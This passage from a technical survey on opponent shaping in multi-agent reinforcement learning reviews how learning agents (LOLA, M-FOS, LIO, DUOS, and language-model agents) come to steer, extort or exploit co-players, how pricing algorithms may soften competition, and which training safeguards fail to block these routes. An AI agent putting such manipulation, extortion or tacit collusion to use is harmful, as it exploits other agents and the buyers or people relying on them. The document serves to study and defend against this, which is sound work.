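where $r_{DC}$ is the payoff for exploiting a cooperator, $r_{CC}$ for mutual cooperation and $r_{DD}$ for mutual defection. With 4, 3, 1 and 0 the threshold is 0.5. With 5, 3, 1 and 0 it is 1, which no discount factor below 1 can exceed, and Foerster and colleagues' payoffs give the same threshold. Bertrand and colleagues' proof therefore does not cover the versions of the game in which researchers usually test LOLA. Other cooperative strategies are still stable there, such as grim trigger, which cooperates until someone defects and then never again.

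Exploration can also prevent cooperation. Bertrand and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 2,000 rounds for each of many combinations of $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$. Cooperation was common when both were small, but it never appeared at $\epsilon=0.2$. Without memory, the game has no fully cooperative resting point.

The most serious limitation of these results is that both players share one table. They therefore switch to cooperation in the same round, whereas a player that switched alone would get the worst payoff and might switch back. Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations with separate tables in which players still cooperated most of the time, though they moved between several strategies. The result also held for a neural network that played itself. It first trained for 500 iterations against a random opponent, then went from constant defection to Pavlov in roughly 6,000 iterations of self-play.

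### German petrol stations

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) looked for similar effects in a real market. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, and Germany publishes detailed station prices. The data do not record which stations adopted the software, so the researchers had to infer adoption.

Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, explain the method in an article with the same main title. They looked for sudden changes in four aspects of each station's pricing: how often it changed its price, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how strongly it responded to the oil price and to local weather. They classified a station as an adopter if the sharpest changes in at least two of these fell within the same four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes occurred in the summer of 2017.

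Stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins. To account for this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. The method works only if a brand's decision affects a station's margin only through the software, not through something else the brand did at the same time.

On this estimate, adoption raised margins by about 15% on average, but stations without a local competitor saw no increase. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% where every station adopted, compared with markets where none did, but didn't rise where only some adopted. (An earlier working-paper version by Assad reported 9% overall and 28% for two-station markets where both adopted.) The pattern suggests that the software softened competition, because better demand prediction alone should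 also have raised margins at stations without competitors.

Where all stations had adopted, they matched a competitor's price cuts faster but were no more likely to follow its price rises. This resembles the retaliation in the simulations, because a price cut wins few customers if rivals match it at once.

The study cannot show how the software came to behave this way. Clark and Ershov say developers disclose little about their algorithms, and outsiders do not observe which one a station uses. According to Harrington (2024), many German stations adopted software from a single company, a2i Systems. Competing stations may therefore have used the same program, which could coordinate them without any station learning about the others. Clark and Ershov also know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by the firms involved.

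The software used in Germany is unlikely to have learned as Calvano and colleagues' simulated sellers did. Their 850,000 periods of learning would take more than 230 years at ten price changes a day, and developers say their programs first train on historical data. The German study is evidence that pricing algorithms can weaken competition, but it does not establish that naive learners did so there.

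### Cooperation at the buyers' expense

Competing sellers face a kind of prisoner's dilemma in which mutual defection produces the low prices that buyers want. Bertrand and colleagues observe that economists treat cooperation between sellers' pricing algorithms as a harm, whereas machine-learning researchers usually treat cooperation as a goal. When naive-learner training leads sellers to defect, buyers gain, so this drawback of the safeguard is a public benefit in some markets.

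Naive-learner training, measure (b), does not provide that benefit, since naive learners colluded in the simulations. Withholding memory, as in a strict form of measure (c), worked better there, but a seller that ignores past prices may miss useful information about its market. Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators could test pricing algorithms in simulated markets before deployment and flag any that punish price cuts. Such a test would detect the harmful strategy itself, regardless of the kind of training that produced it.

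### Sharing the reward

Developers who want cooperation can change the agents' rewards. Suppose each agent in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 receives its own payoff plus $w$ times its co-player's. Against a cooperator, cooperating is then worth $3+3w$ and defecting 5, so cooperation is better if $w$ exceeds 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth $5w$ and defecting $1+w$, so cooperation is better if $w$ exceeds 1/4. When $w$ is above 2/3, naive learners therefore have a reason to cooperate whatever the other does, without either needing to shape the other.

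A stop-gradient also does little harm when both agents maximise the same total, because it then changes only the size of the correction to the naive gradient.

Getting everyone to adopt the shared reward is difficult. In a single round, an agent with $w=1$ cooperates even with a selfish co-player, which then gets 5 while the agent gets 0. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, rule out training on one global reward because it does not scale easily to large populations and self-interested parties may refuse it. The developer also has to decide whose rewards to include. If the shared reward includes two sellers' profits but not their buyers' rewards, the sellers act as a cartel.

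### Rational Policy Gradient

A different approach uses opponent shaping during training but keeps it out of the deployed agents. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) introduces it to solve a problem with adversarial training, in which one agent learns to expose another's weaknesses by lowering the other's score. In a cooperative game, the adversary can do this by sabotage. If one of its actions ruins the game for both players, it will always take that action, and its partner learns nothing useful.

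Lauffer and colleagues therefore require every adversary to be rational: its policy must be a best response to at least one policy its partner could play. To enforce this, they pair each adversary, called a base agent, with a manipulator. The base agent only tries to increase its own reward in games with its manipulator. The manipulator pursues the developer's objective, such as finding weaknesses in a third agent, but can do so only by influencing what the base agent learns.

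One update goes as follows. The software copies the base agents and lets each copy take one or more ordinary learning steps against its manipulator:

$$\theta_i'=\theta_i+\alpha_1\nabla_{\theta_i}U_i(\theta_i,\theta_i^M),$$

where $U_i$ is the base agent's own reward, $\theta_i$ are its parameters and $\theta_i^M$ those of its manipulator. The updated copies then play with each other, and the software scores the result on the developer's objective $O_i$. Each manipulator differentiates this score through the copies' learning:

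$$\theta_i^M\leftarrow\theta_i^M+\alpha_2\nabla_{\theta_i^M}O_i(\theta_1',\ldots,\theta_m').$$

Finally, the real base agents take one ordinary step against their manipulators. In the larger games, they also train a little with the partners they will meet in evaluation, so that these are not completely unfamiliar. The developer discards the manipulators after training.

The manipulators affect the objective only through the copies' learning steps, so a stop-gradient on those steps would leave the manipulators with no training signal. The base agents never receive a gradient through any agent's learning.

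Lauffer and colleagues tested the method in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. They wanted agents with different strategies, so they rewarded each for scoring well with its own training partner and badly with other agents. In the simplest kitchen, the scores were:

| Training method | Score with own partner | Score with other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial diversity | 240 | 1.25 |
| CoMeDi, an earlier attempt to prevent sabotage | 220 | 2 |
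| Adversarial diversity with Rational Policy Gradient | 240 | 240 |

The agents in the first two rows stood in front of the plate dispenser to stop unfamiliar partners from finishing a dish. Agents trained with Rational Policy Gradient did not do this, and the kitchen turned out to offer hardly any truly incompatible strategies.

The method also exposed weaknesses that sabotage would have hidden. One agent scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with an adversary that moved around the kitchen anticlockwise, because it had learned to expect clockwise movement. In a coin-collecting game, an agent trained against itself scored 0.98 in training and 0.16 under the strongest attack. An agent trained with one of the new methods scored 0.93 in training and 0.84 under the same attack.

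These results come mostly from games in which the players share a reward, so there was no mutual defection to escape. The prisoner's dilemma was not tested. In the one-round version, the method could only produce defectors, because defection is the only best response to any policy. In the repeated version, tit-for-tat is a best response to some policies, so a manipulator might lead a base agent to adopt it, but this has not been tested. In a one-round game of chicken, a rational adversary learned to go straight every time and force its victim to swerve.

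Much also depends on the manipulator's objective. If a developer set it to the base agent's lifetime return against other learners, the base agent could end up shaping them, even though its own update never rewarded shaping. Manipulators also made training about three times slower in the experiments on diversity. The gradients were noisy enough to need large batches, and Lauffer and colleagues have no proof that the base agents end up rational.

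### Learning to Incentivize Others

Yang and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach and give the deployed agents an explicit way to shape each other. An agent using their method, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), has an ordinary policy and a separate incentive function that pays rewards to other agents. The recipients learn from these payments as they do from any other reward. After they have updated their policies, everyone plays again, and the giver adjusts its incentive function to increase

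$$J^i(\hat\theta)-\alpha L(\eta^i).$$

Here $\eta^i$ are the parameters of the incentive function, $\hat\theta$ the updated policies, $J^i$ the giver's own reward from the game and $L$ the amount of incentives it gave out, weighted by $\alpha$. The incentives affect $J^i$ only through what the recipients learn. A stop-gradient on the recipients' updates would therefore leave only the penalty on $L$, and the giver would learn to give no incentives.

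In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two LIO agents came close to full cooperation. In another game, one player must take a small penalty to pull a lever so that the other can leave through a door and collect 10 points. Two LIO agents approached the best possible total of 9, while ordinary policy-gradient learners ended with a negative total. Adding an action that let ordinary learners give reward to each other helped only sometimes. Yang and colleagues explain that the reward changes the recipient's behaviour only in later episodes, and ordinary training does not credit the giver for those changes.

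In Cleanup, which poses the same conflict between cleaning and harvesting as CleanUp-lite, one LIO agent cleaned while the other harvested and rewarded the cleaner. They collected nearly as many apples as agents trained centrally on their joint reward. Agents with a built-in aversion to inequality did worse, so not every prosocial reward is enough to achieve this result.

LIO can also be used to exploit other learners. When Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary policy-gradient learner in the prisoner's dilemma, the LIO agent paid its partner to cooperate and then defected. Their combined reward from the game approached -3, with about 0 for the LIO agent and -3 for its partner. Not counting the payments, the partner would have done better under mutual defection, which gives each player -2. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that preventing such misuse is an open problem. A separate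 payment channel should at least be easier to monitor than shaping through ordinary moves, because a developer can record every payment.

### When naive learners cooperate

Learners can escape mutual defection without learning-awareness. In simulations, Q-learners did so when they could remember the previous round, gave enough weight to future rewards, and either explored less over time or explored very little throughout. The payoffs also had to make a cooperative strategy stable. The proof for the prisoner's dilemma additionally requires suitable starting values. Q-learners did not cooperate without memory or with constant heavy exploration, and short-sighted sellers hardly colluded.

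But memory and patience are not sufficient. Foerster and colleagues' naive policy-gradient learners also remembered one round and had a discount factor of 0.96, yet they nearly always defected. One plausible reason is that a Q-learner switches abruptly from one definite response to another, so it can find by chance a strategy that rewards cooperation. A gradient learner that starts by cooperating about half the time, whatever its co-player does, changes in small steps, and the first steps lead towards defection. The experiments also used different payoffs and starting points, so they do not show which difference matters most.

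A developer who adopts measure (b) therefore cannot predict whether the agents will cooperate just from knowing that they do not shape each other. The result may depend on the choice between Q-learning and policy gradients, which developers usually make for other reasons. Weis and colleagues found another route to cooperation, in which sequence models trained in a mixed pool of co-players learned to cooperate without any gradient through the co-players' learning.

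## Experiments in which shaping appears without a gradient through the co-player

Most reinforcement learning has no gradient through the co-player for a stop-gradient to remove. It reinforces whatever actions tend to precede high reward, and some of those actions may lead to high reward by changing what a co-player learns.

### How trial and error rewards steering

Most policy-gradient methods use a likelihood-ratio estimator, also called a score-function estimator. The agent samples actions and adjusts the probability of each according to the reward that follows it:

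$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\Big].$$

Here $a_t$ is the agent's action at time $t$, $h_t$ is what the agent has observed by then, and $R_t$ is all the counted reward from that time on.

The probability of a whole history of play is the product of the agent's action probabilities, the co-player's action probabilities and the probabilities of the co-player's learning steps, so its logarithm is a sum. If the co-player learns only from the actions it observes, the agent's parameters appear only in the terms for the agent's own actions, and the other terms have zero derivative with respect to those parameters. The co-player's learning still affects the policy gradient through $R_t$, because it changes the agent's later rewards.

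In a small example with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the agent plays two one-round matches against a co-player that defects in the first. If the agent also defects in the first match, the co-player cooperates in the second with probability 0.1. If the agent cooperates, the co-player's learning step raises this probability to 0.6. The agent always defects in the second match, which earns it 5 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector.

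| | Agent defects in match one | Agent cooperates in match one |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in match one | 1 | 0 |
| Expected reward in match two | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| Total | 2.4 | 3.4 |

The agent cooperates in the first match to make the co-player more willing to cooperate. This loses the agent 1 point, but it gains 2 in the second match by exploiting that willingness.

Let $p$ be the agent's probability of cooperating in match one, and let a single parameter $\theta$ set the log-odds of $p$. The likelihood-ratio gradient is $p(1-p)(R_C-R_D)$, where $R_C$ and $R_D$ are the expected counted rewards if the agent cooperates or defects in match one. At $p=0.5$, the gradient is $0.25\times(0-1)=-0.25$ when only rewards from match one count, so the agent learns to defect. When rewards from both matches count, the gradient is $0.25\times(3.4-2.4)=+0.25$, so the agent learns to cooperate in match one as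 bait.

The software works the same way whether the probabilities 0.1 and 0.6 come from a neural network, a lookup table or a person. A stop-gradient on the co-player's update would not change either gradient. The result depends on the weight $w$ that training gives to the second match. The bait is worthwhile if $2w$ is more than 1. Naive-learner training, measure (b), sets $w$ to zero.

Sampling noise makes the incentive harder to learn but does not remove it. In this example, 25 trials of each action would make the 1-point difference about twice its standard error. A real co-player that learned slowly from many sources would respond much less to one action, so the agent would need far more trials to detect the effect.

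### Model-Free Opponent Shaping

M-FOS, the shaping method that learned to extort naive learners without special encouragement, applies this kind of credit to a long series of matches. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) treats the whole series as one larger game, called a meta-game. In each move of the meta-game, the agent chooses a policy for the next match, and its reward is its return from that match. The co-player then takes its own learning step. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a meta-game lasts 100 matches, and the agent observes the policies that both players used in the previous match.

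The agent learns a meta-policy that maps those two policies to its next one. Lu and colleagues trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method, and separately with a genetic algorithm, which mutates a population of meta-policies and keeps the best. PPO uses no derivative of the co-player's learning step, and the genetic algorithm uses no gradient at all. For each pairing, they reported the better of the two results. The following scores are for payoffs of 0, -1, -2 and -3.

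| Agent and co-player | Agent's score | Co-player's score |
|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | -1.98 | -1.98 |
| LOLA and a naive learner | -1.30 | -1.52 |
| M-FOS and a naive learner | -0.51 | -2.14 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | -0.73 | -2.09 |
| Two M-FOS agents | -1.01 | -1.01 |

The naive learner scores lower against M-FOS than it would by always defecting, which guarantees at least -2. This happens because it improves only one gradient step at a time. In the run that Lu and colleagues illustrate, M-FOS first plays tit-for-tat until the learner is cooperative enough. It then alternates between an extortion-like policy and plain defection, so the learner keeps changing direction without reaching a good reply. LOLA looks only one step ahead and cannot plan such a sequence.

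These scores strengthen the case for a safeguard. LOLA's shaping raises a naive learner's score, but M-FOS lowers it below what two naive learners get when they play each other. M-FOS is therefore the more harmful method, and a stop-gradient cannot affect it.

Faster learning only partly protects the co-player. Lu and colleagues built a co-player that, before each match, sees the agent's next policy and takes a thousand gradient steps towards the best reply. M-FOS still averaged -0.71 against it, with a policy close to the extortion strategies of Press and Dyson.

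M-FOS found the strategy that exploits LOLA when trained with a genetic algorithm, but not with PPO. With PPO, M-FOS scored -1.03 and LOLA scored -1.02, close to mutual cooperation.

Two M-FOS agents cooperated with each other only after training on a curriculum. Lu and colleagues first trained each agent against naive learners, then gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents until no naive learners remained. Most of the final policies resembled tit-for-tat. The curriculum fits the explanation by Meulemans and colleagues, in which agents first learn to extort naive learners and then become fairer by playing each other.

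The agent also doesn't need direct access to the co-player's policy. In the Coin Game, M-FOS observes only the effects of the co-player's past actions. It scored 44.26 against a PPO learner, which scored -24.62 and learned to take more coins of its own colour. Two PPO learners playing each other scored 4.25 each.

In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) independently confirmed the main result by rerunning M-FOS against naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma with the original payoffs. In two runs, M-FOS scored about -0.48 and the naive learner about -2.17.

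### Advantage Alignment

Some methods shape by design without keeping the derivative that LOLA uses. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, build the shaping into the number that multiplies each action's gradient. In ordinary policy-gradient training, this number is the action's advantage, meaning how much better the action turned out than the agent's average in that situation. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's advantage $A^1_t$ with

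$$A^*_t=A^1_t+\beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k\Big)A^2_t,$$

where $A^2_t$ is the co-player's advantage, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\beta$ sets the strength of the shaping.

The sum in brackets measures how well the agent has done so far. The extra term reinforces actions that help the co-player if the sum is positive, and actions that hurt the co-player if it is negative. Suppose the sum is 2, the co-player's advantage is 0.5 and $\beta\gamma$ is 1. An action with an advantage of -0.8 for the agent then counts as +0.2, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat it. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) applies the rule to language models and presents its simple interpretation and mathematical derivation as advantages.

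The derivation assumes that the co-player chooses actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with their expected returns. The agent changes the co-player's choices by changing those returns. The conference submission, *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2025), also proves that LOLA's update can take a similar form, as a product of the two players' advantages, if the policies' parameters meet a certain condition. The rule therefore has much the same effect as LOLA but needs only the first derivatives of the agent's own action probabilities.

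A stop-gradient would change nothing here, because the software already treats $A^2_t$ as a constant. A developer would have to delete the extra term, which amounts to measure (b). Withholding the co-player's rewards might also work, since the agent uses them to estimate $A^2_t$.

In the submission's experiments on the prisoner's dilemma, agents that remembered the whole match learned a policy close to tit-for-tat, averaged over ten random seeds. Lee and colleagues found no released code for the experiment and rebuilt the method on related code, but none of their six runs reproduced the result. The derivation does not depend on that experiment, but the failed reproduction weakens the evidence that the rule reliably produces cooperation.

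### Shaping within a single match

M-FOS needs a return that spans several of the co-player's updates, so measure (b) would prevent this kind of shaping by counting less reward. That solution can't be used for the agents Weis and colleagues studied, because those agents exploit learning that happens within a match.

The experiments use an iterated prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. In each round, a player scores 1 point for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 2 for exploiting a cooperator and -1 for being exploited. Each learning agent is a small recurrent network that takes in the full history of the current match. It plays half its matches against another learning agent and half against fixed memory-one policies, each with five randomly drawn probabilities. The agent isn't told which kind of co-player it faces.

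Weis and colleagues trained the agents in two ways. One was advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard policy-gradient method that treats other agents as part of the environment. The other was a new method, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), in which a network learns to predict the actions, observations and rewards in recorded matches. To choose a move, the PPI agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and estimates a value $\hat Q$ for each action. It then picks action $a$ with probability proportional to

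$$p(a\mid x)\,\exp\big(\beta\hat Q(x,a)\big),$$

where $x$ is the history so far, $p$ is the network's own prediction of what the agent would do, and $\beta$ controls how far the agent departs from that prediction. The network then trains on the new matches as well as the old ones, so it gradually absorbs the improvements. Neither method differentiates through a co-player's learning, and in both the return ends with the match.

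Agents of both kinds ended up cooperating with each other across ten random seeds. To find out why, Weis and colleagues reproduced the process in steps.

In the first experiment, a PPI agent trained against the random fixed policies alone. No single strategy is the best reply to all of these policies. Defection is best against a co-player that ignores the agent's moves, while cooperation may be best against one that reciprocates. The agent learned to use the early rounds to identify what kind of co-player it faced, then switched to the best reply. This is in-context learning, because the network's weights do not change during the match.

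Next, they froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one by making cooperation on unfair terms the frozen agent's best available reply. With PPI, the new agent earned about 0.9 points a round. When they repeated both steps with A2C, the new agent earned about 1.25, more than mutual cooperation would give. The irregular play in the A2C matches suggests a complicated adversarial strategy, whereas the PPI agent's behaviour looks more like ordinary extortion.

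Finally, they took two PPI agents that had learned extortion and trained them against each other. Within a match, each agent pushed the other's in-context learning towards cooperation. The weight updates then reinforced the more cooperative behaviour, and both agents also became cooperative across matches. In the mixed pool, all of this happens in one training run. Partway through that run, the agents tried to extort each other early in a match and cooperated more later.

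Two ablations each returned the agents to mutual defection. In one, the agents received the co-player's identity at the start of the match, either as the full set of probabilities for a fixed policy or as a marker for another learning agent. They no longer had to infer this from play, so they did not need to adapt during matches with other learners. In the other, the agents trained only against another learning agent, without the random policies, so they did not need a general ability to adapt. Both ablations removed the in-context learning that a co-player could exploit, and with it the pressure towards cooperation.

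These experiments satisfy the definition of measure (b), because the counted return ends before any co-player updates its weights. The co-player's policy is fixed during the match, but it responds to the history of play, and training rewards an agent for using those responses, just as it rewards cooperating with tit-for-tat. For the training algorithm, exploiting an in-context learner is the same task as finding the best reply to a fixed strategy. A developer who wanted to prevent this exploitation by counting less reward would have to cut the return off within the match, which would also remove the agent's incentive to reciprocate.

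In the identity ablation, agents that knew their co-player's parameters defected, whereas agents without that information learned to shape. This is also a problem for measure (c), because withholding parameters may encourage in-context learning and make shaping more likely. Removing the agent's memory of the current match should prevent it from adapting, but Weis and colleagues did not test this.

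When two A2C agents started from extortion policies, they moved towards cooperation at first, but some pairs later fell back to mutual defection, depending on the random seed. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. They also chose training settings separately for each A2C experiment and reported the best. Their explanation extends the one by Meulemans and colleagues, and Meulemans co-authored both papers, so the two do not independently confirm it. All of the results come from one game and from networks far smaller than a language model, though Weis and colleagues argue that language models already have the two ingredients, in-context learning and varied training.

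### An update rule that learns to shape

Shaping can also become part of an agent's learning rule. Lee and colleagues describe such a rule, called Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping (DUOS), in a preprint under review. After each match, a small network takes in the agent's own record of play and payoffs, and outputs a change to the agent's log-odds of cooperating in each of the five memory-one situations. The agent applies the change and plays the next match. Lee and colleagues train this network in advance, over many lifetimes of 100 matches with 20 rounds each, and then freeze it. Every lifetime begins with a random policy, so anything the agent achieves comes from the update rule.

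The training uses the same estimator as the two-match example, with a change of policy in place of an action. The researchers add random noise to each change and reinforce the noisy changes that lead to better results later in the lifetime:

$$\hat g_k=(G_k-b_k)\,\nabla_\eta\log\bar\pi_\eta(\tilde y_k\mid\mathcal H_k).$$

Here $\tilde y_k$ is the noisy change after match $k$, $\mathcal H_k$ is the agent's record so far, $\eta$ are the rule's parameters, and $\bar\pi_\eta$ is the probability the rule gives each noisy change. $G_k$ is the weighted value of all the policies that follow. The baseline $b_k$ is the average of $G_k$ in three other lifetimes that started from the same policies. The calculation does not differentiate through the game, the co-player's update or the agent's own parameter update. Lee and colleagues chose this approach because gradients through a long series of learning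 steps can grow out of control, especially when two agents are learning.

In the first stage of training, the mixture of opponents gave 40% of the weight to copies of the rule, 40% to naive learners, 10% to agents that nearly always cooperate, and 10% to agents that nearly always defect. Lee and colleagues then added six rounds in which they trained new opponents to exploit the current rule and included them in the mixture.

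With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a DUOS agent averaged 3.96 points a round over 50 matches against a naive learner, which averaged 0.90. In the last match the naive learner cooperated 92.9% of the time, and the DUOS agent earned 4.39 points a round. As with M-FOS, the naive learner would have scored more by always defecting.

A control experiment shows that the exploitation depends on changes in the agent's policy. Lee and colleagues took the policy that DUOS had reached by match 50 and played it unchanged against the same naive learner from the first match. The learner cooperated only 14.1% of the time in the last match, and the fixed policy averaged 1.42. The agent must therefore have used earlier policies to lure the naive learner into cooperating and later ones to exploit it. This control doesn't rule out shaping by a fixed policy, since the match-50 policy was only the last stage of a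 changing strategy. According to Lee and colleagues, an earlier method, the Good Shepherd, optimises a fixed policy that shapes learners.

Two DUOS agents cooperated in 93.4% of rounds, and in 99.8% by the end. Agents from different training runs also cooperated with each other. When copies of the rule trained together, each received the average of both players' values, so this cooperation comes at least partly from a shared reward and does not show that two rules trained purely on their own returns would cooperate. Values were not shared in matches with naive learners, where the rule learned to exploit its co-player.

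DUOS complicates an audit of measure (b). At deployment, the agent updates after each match from its own experience, much as an ordinary learner does, and the frozen network computes no long-run return. The incentive to shape came earlier, when the researchers trained the rule. The rule kept some of its effect in games it had not been trained on. In chicken, the rule trained on the prisoner's dilemma scored 3.51 against a naive learner's 1.74. A developer who adopted a ready-made update rule could therefore introduce shaping without counting any reward beyond the current match.

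In Lee and colleagues' tournament, the standard M-FOS agent, which receives the co-player's policy after each match, scored 3.88 against a naive learner's 1.08. A version that had only its own policy and the moves of the last match scored 3.13 against 1.83. Withholding the co-player's policy seems to have reduced the exploitation without ending it, although the two versions also used different networks. DUOS exploited the naive learner more than either version did, although it had no access to the co-player's policy, parameters or payoffs at deployment.

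DUOS did not shape its co-player in the Coin Game. Its rule there could only shrink or reverse parts of an ordinary policy-gradient step, and after training it left the step almost unchanged. So optimizing lifetime return does not guarantee shaping if the form of the rule is unsuited to it.

In the preprint, Lee and colleagues also rebuilt COALA-PG, for which they found no released code. Their version learned to shape naive learners but did not reproduce the original results from mixed populations. Flaws in their reconstruction may explain this, but the claim that mixing naive and learning-aware agents leads to cooperation needs more independent testing.

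### Selection by an outer loop

Krueger and colleagues showed in an experiment that an outer loop that selects among agents can undo measure (b). Each of their learners played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action, with the following rewards.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | -1/2 | -1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating loses half a point now and gains one point at the next step. A learner that always cooperates gets 0 points per step, while one that always defects gets -1/2. The learners used a likelihood-ratio estimator with a discount factor of zero, so they gave cooperation no credit for the later point. On their own, they almost always learned to defect, as intended.

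Krueger and colleagues then placed the same learners in population-based training. Every $T$ steps, an outer procedure compared the learners' latest rewards, replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and slightly changed all the learning rates. They tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. With large populations and small $T$, the learners often came to cooperate, although the reward and the inner learning rule had not changed. A larger population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and frequent selection gives that learner more chances to be copied.

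One explanation is that the outer procedure works over a longer period than the learners do. To check this, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer likelihood-ratio estimator that maximised the total reward over $T$ steps. Cooperation appeared only when $T$ was greater than 1. In the two-match example, too, the bait is worthwhile only if the later reward is counted.

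Population-based training produced cooperation even at $T=1$, so a longer horizon cannot fully explain it. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated at the previous step, so it tends to be in the better situation. After the first step, a constant defector scores -1/2 and a constant cooperator scores 0. A procedure that compares only their latest rewards will therefore favour the cooperator, even though defecting would earn either of them more at that step.

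The same correlation can mislead a learner that has no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues ran a Q-learner with a discount factor of zero that explored 10% of the time. In 10 of 30 runs it learned to cooperate most of the time, because its cooperation mostly followed earlier cooperation and its defection mostly followed earlier defection. This required starting the Q-learner with one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Without that memory, it always learned to defect.

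These learners had no observations or memory, and each policy was a single number, the probability of defecting. The outer loop could still select for cooperation, so withholding information, measure (c), would not have prevented it. Measure (b) was already in place within each learner.

Krueger and colleagues' remedy is context swapping. They run as many copies of the environment as there are learners and move every learner to a different copy at each step. If there are more learners than steps between selections, no learner returns to the same copy before the next selection. When a learner cooperates, the benefit goes to the next learner in that copy, so cooperating improves a competitor's score instead of the learner's own.

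In the prisoner's dilemma, swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of learners without an outer loop, except in a population of 10 with selection after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With swapping, the Q-learner also did not settle on cooperation in any run.

Context swapping failed in a simulation of content recommendation with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Users grew more interested in the topics they were shown, and user types that liked their recommendations visited more often. Compared with ordinary training, population-based training made the recommenders more accurate but also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster, although it caused less change among recommenders with an accuracy below 60%. Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the changes. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable there because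 the copies of the recommender become different from one another, so swapping moves a recommender suited to one group of users to a group with different tastes.

A multi-agent version would rotate agents among co-players, so that no agent stays with a co-player long enough to benefit from having shaped it. Rotation would be much less effective if all the co-players were instances of one model that learned from pooled data, because an agent's influence on one would reach them all. It also would not affect shaping within a match unless the developer changed partners during the match, which would eliminate repeated interaction.

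### Which measures block which routes

The table covers each measure separately. Measure (a) does not prevent shaping where training computes no derivative for it to block. The evidence on outer loops comes from learners that played against past versions of themselves. No one has yet run the same test with separate co-players.

| Route to shaping | (a) Stop-gradient | (b) Naive-learner training | (c) Withheld memory or information |
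|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative of a predicted learning step (LOLA) | Blocks | Blocks | Leaves open if the agent can estimate the co-player's policy from play; untested without a record of play |
| Lifetime return (M-FOS, COALA-PG, DUOS) | Leaves open | Blocks, unless the agent's update rule was itself trained on lifetime return | Leaves open if only the co-player's policy and parameters are withheld; a fixed extortion policy needs no record of earlier matches |
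| Product of advantages (Advantage Alignment) | Leaves open | Blocks | Untested; withholding the co-player's rewards might work |
| In-context learning within a match (A2C and PPI agents) | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open if only the co-player's identity and parameters are withheld; untested without memory of the current match |
| Selection by an outer loop (population-based training) | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open |

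## Tests on language models and people

Language models start with many social habits, learned from human writing and then from training that rewards helpful answers, unlike most of the agents described so far, which were lookup tables or small networks that started with none. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that models given multi-round prompts tended to cooperate instead of settling at the Nash equilibrium in two kinds of game, one of them a Cournot game, in which firms choose how much to produce. The results depended on the prompt and the model, and the models adapted only through their prompts.

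### Ordinary reinforcement learning on cooperative models

Further training can remove this cooperation. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues trained open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families as naive learners, each maximising its own reward. For the iterated prisoner's dilemma, they hid the name of the game and called the moves A and B to keep the models from recalling well-known strategies. Every model's score started above the mutual-defection level and gradually fell to it.

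They also designed a game with conversation, Trust-and-Split, in which two players repeatedly divide ten coins. Each player privately draws rock, paper or scissors, and each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each sends one message, then both state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, they get shares in proportion to their requests. The players do best if they report their hands truthfully and give all the coins to whoever values them more, which averages 50 points each per round. The naive learners told the truth about their hands but asked for every coin, so each got five. Those were worth 50 points to one player and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5.

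The same researchers trained Qwen models with Advantage Alignment, then repeated the training without its shaping term, which is a close test of measure (b), naive-learner training. Agents trained with the term averaged 2.96 points a round in the prisoner's dilemma and 41.3 in Trust-and-Split. Those trained without it averaged 1.0 and 29.0, and every run ended in greedy play.

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) trains small language models by reinforcement learning in market games and, as Calvano and colleagues did, forces deviations to test for punishment. It classifies Q-learners as punishing deviations in a pricing game, but attributes their outcome in one version of a trading game to a bias in learning.

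### A language model that shapes its co-player

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (ICLR 2026), Segura, Hailes and Musolesi trained one language model to steer another's learning. Earlier methods did not suit language models. LOLA requires second derivatives, and the computation for these grows with the square of the number of parameters. M-FOS requires a second, outer agent that sets the policy of the agent playing the game. A later method, SHAPER, combines the two agents in one recurrent network, whose internal state carries information from one episode to the next. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have no such state.

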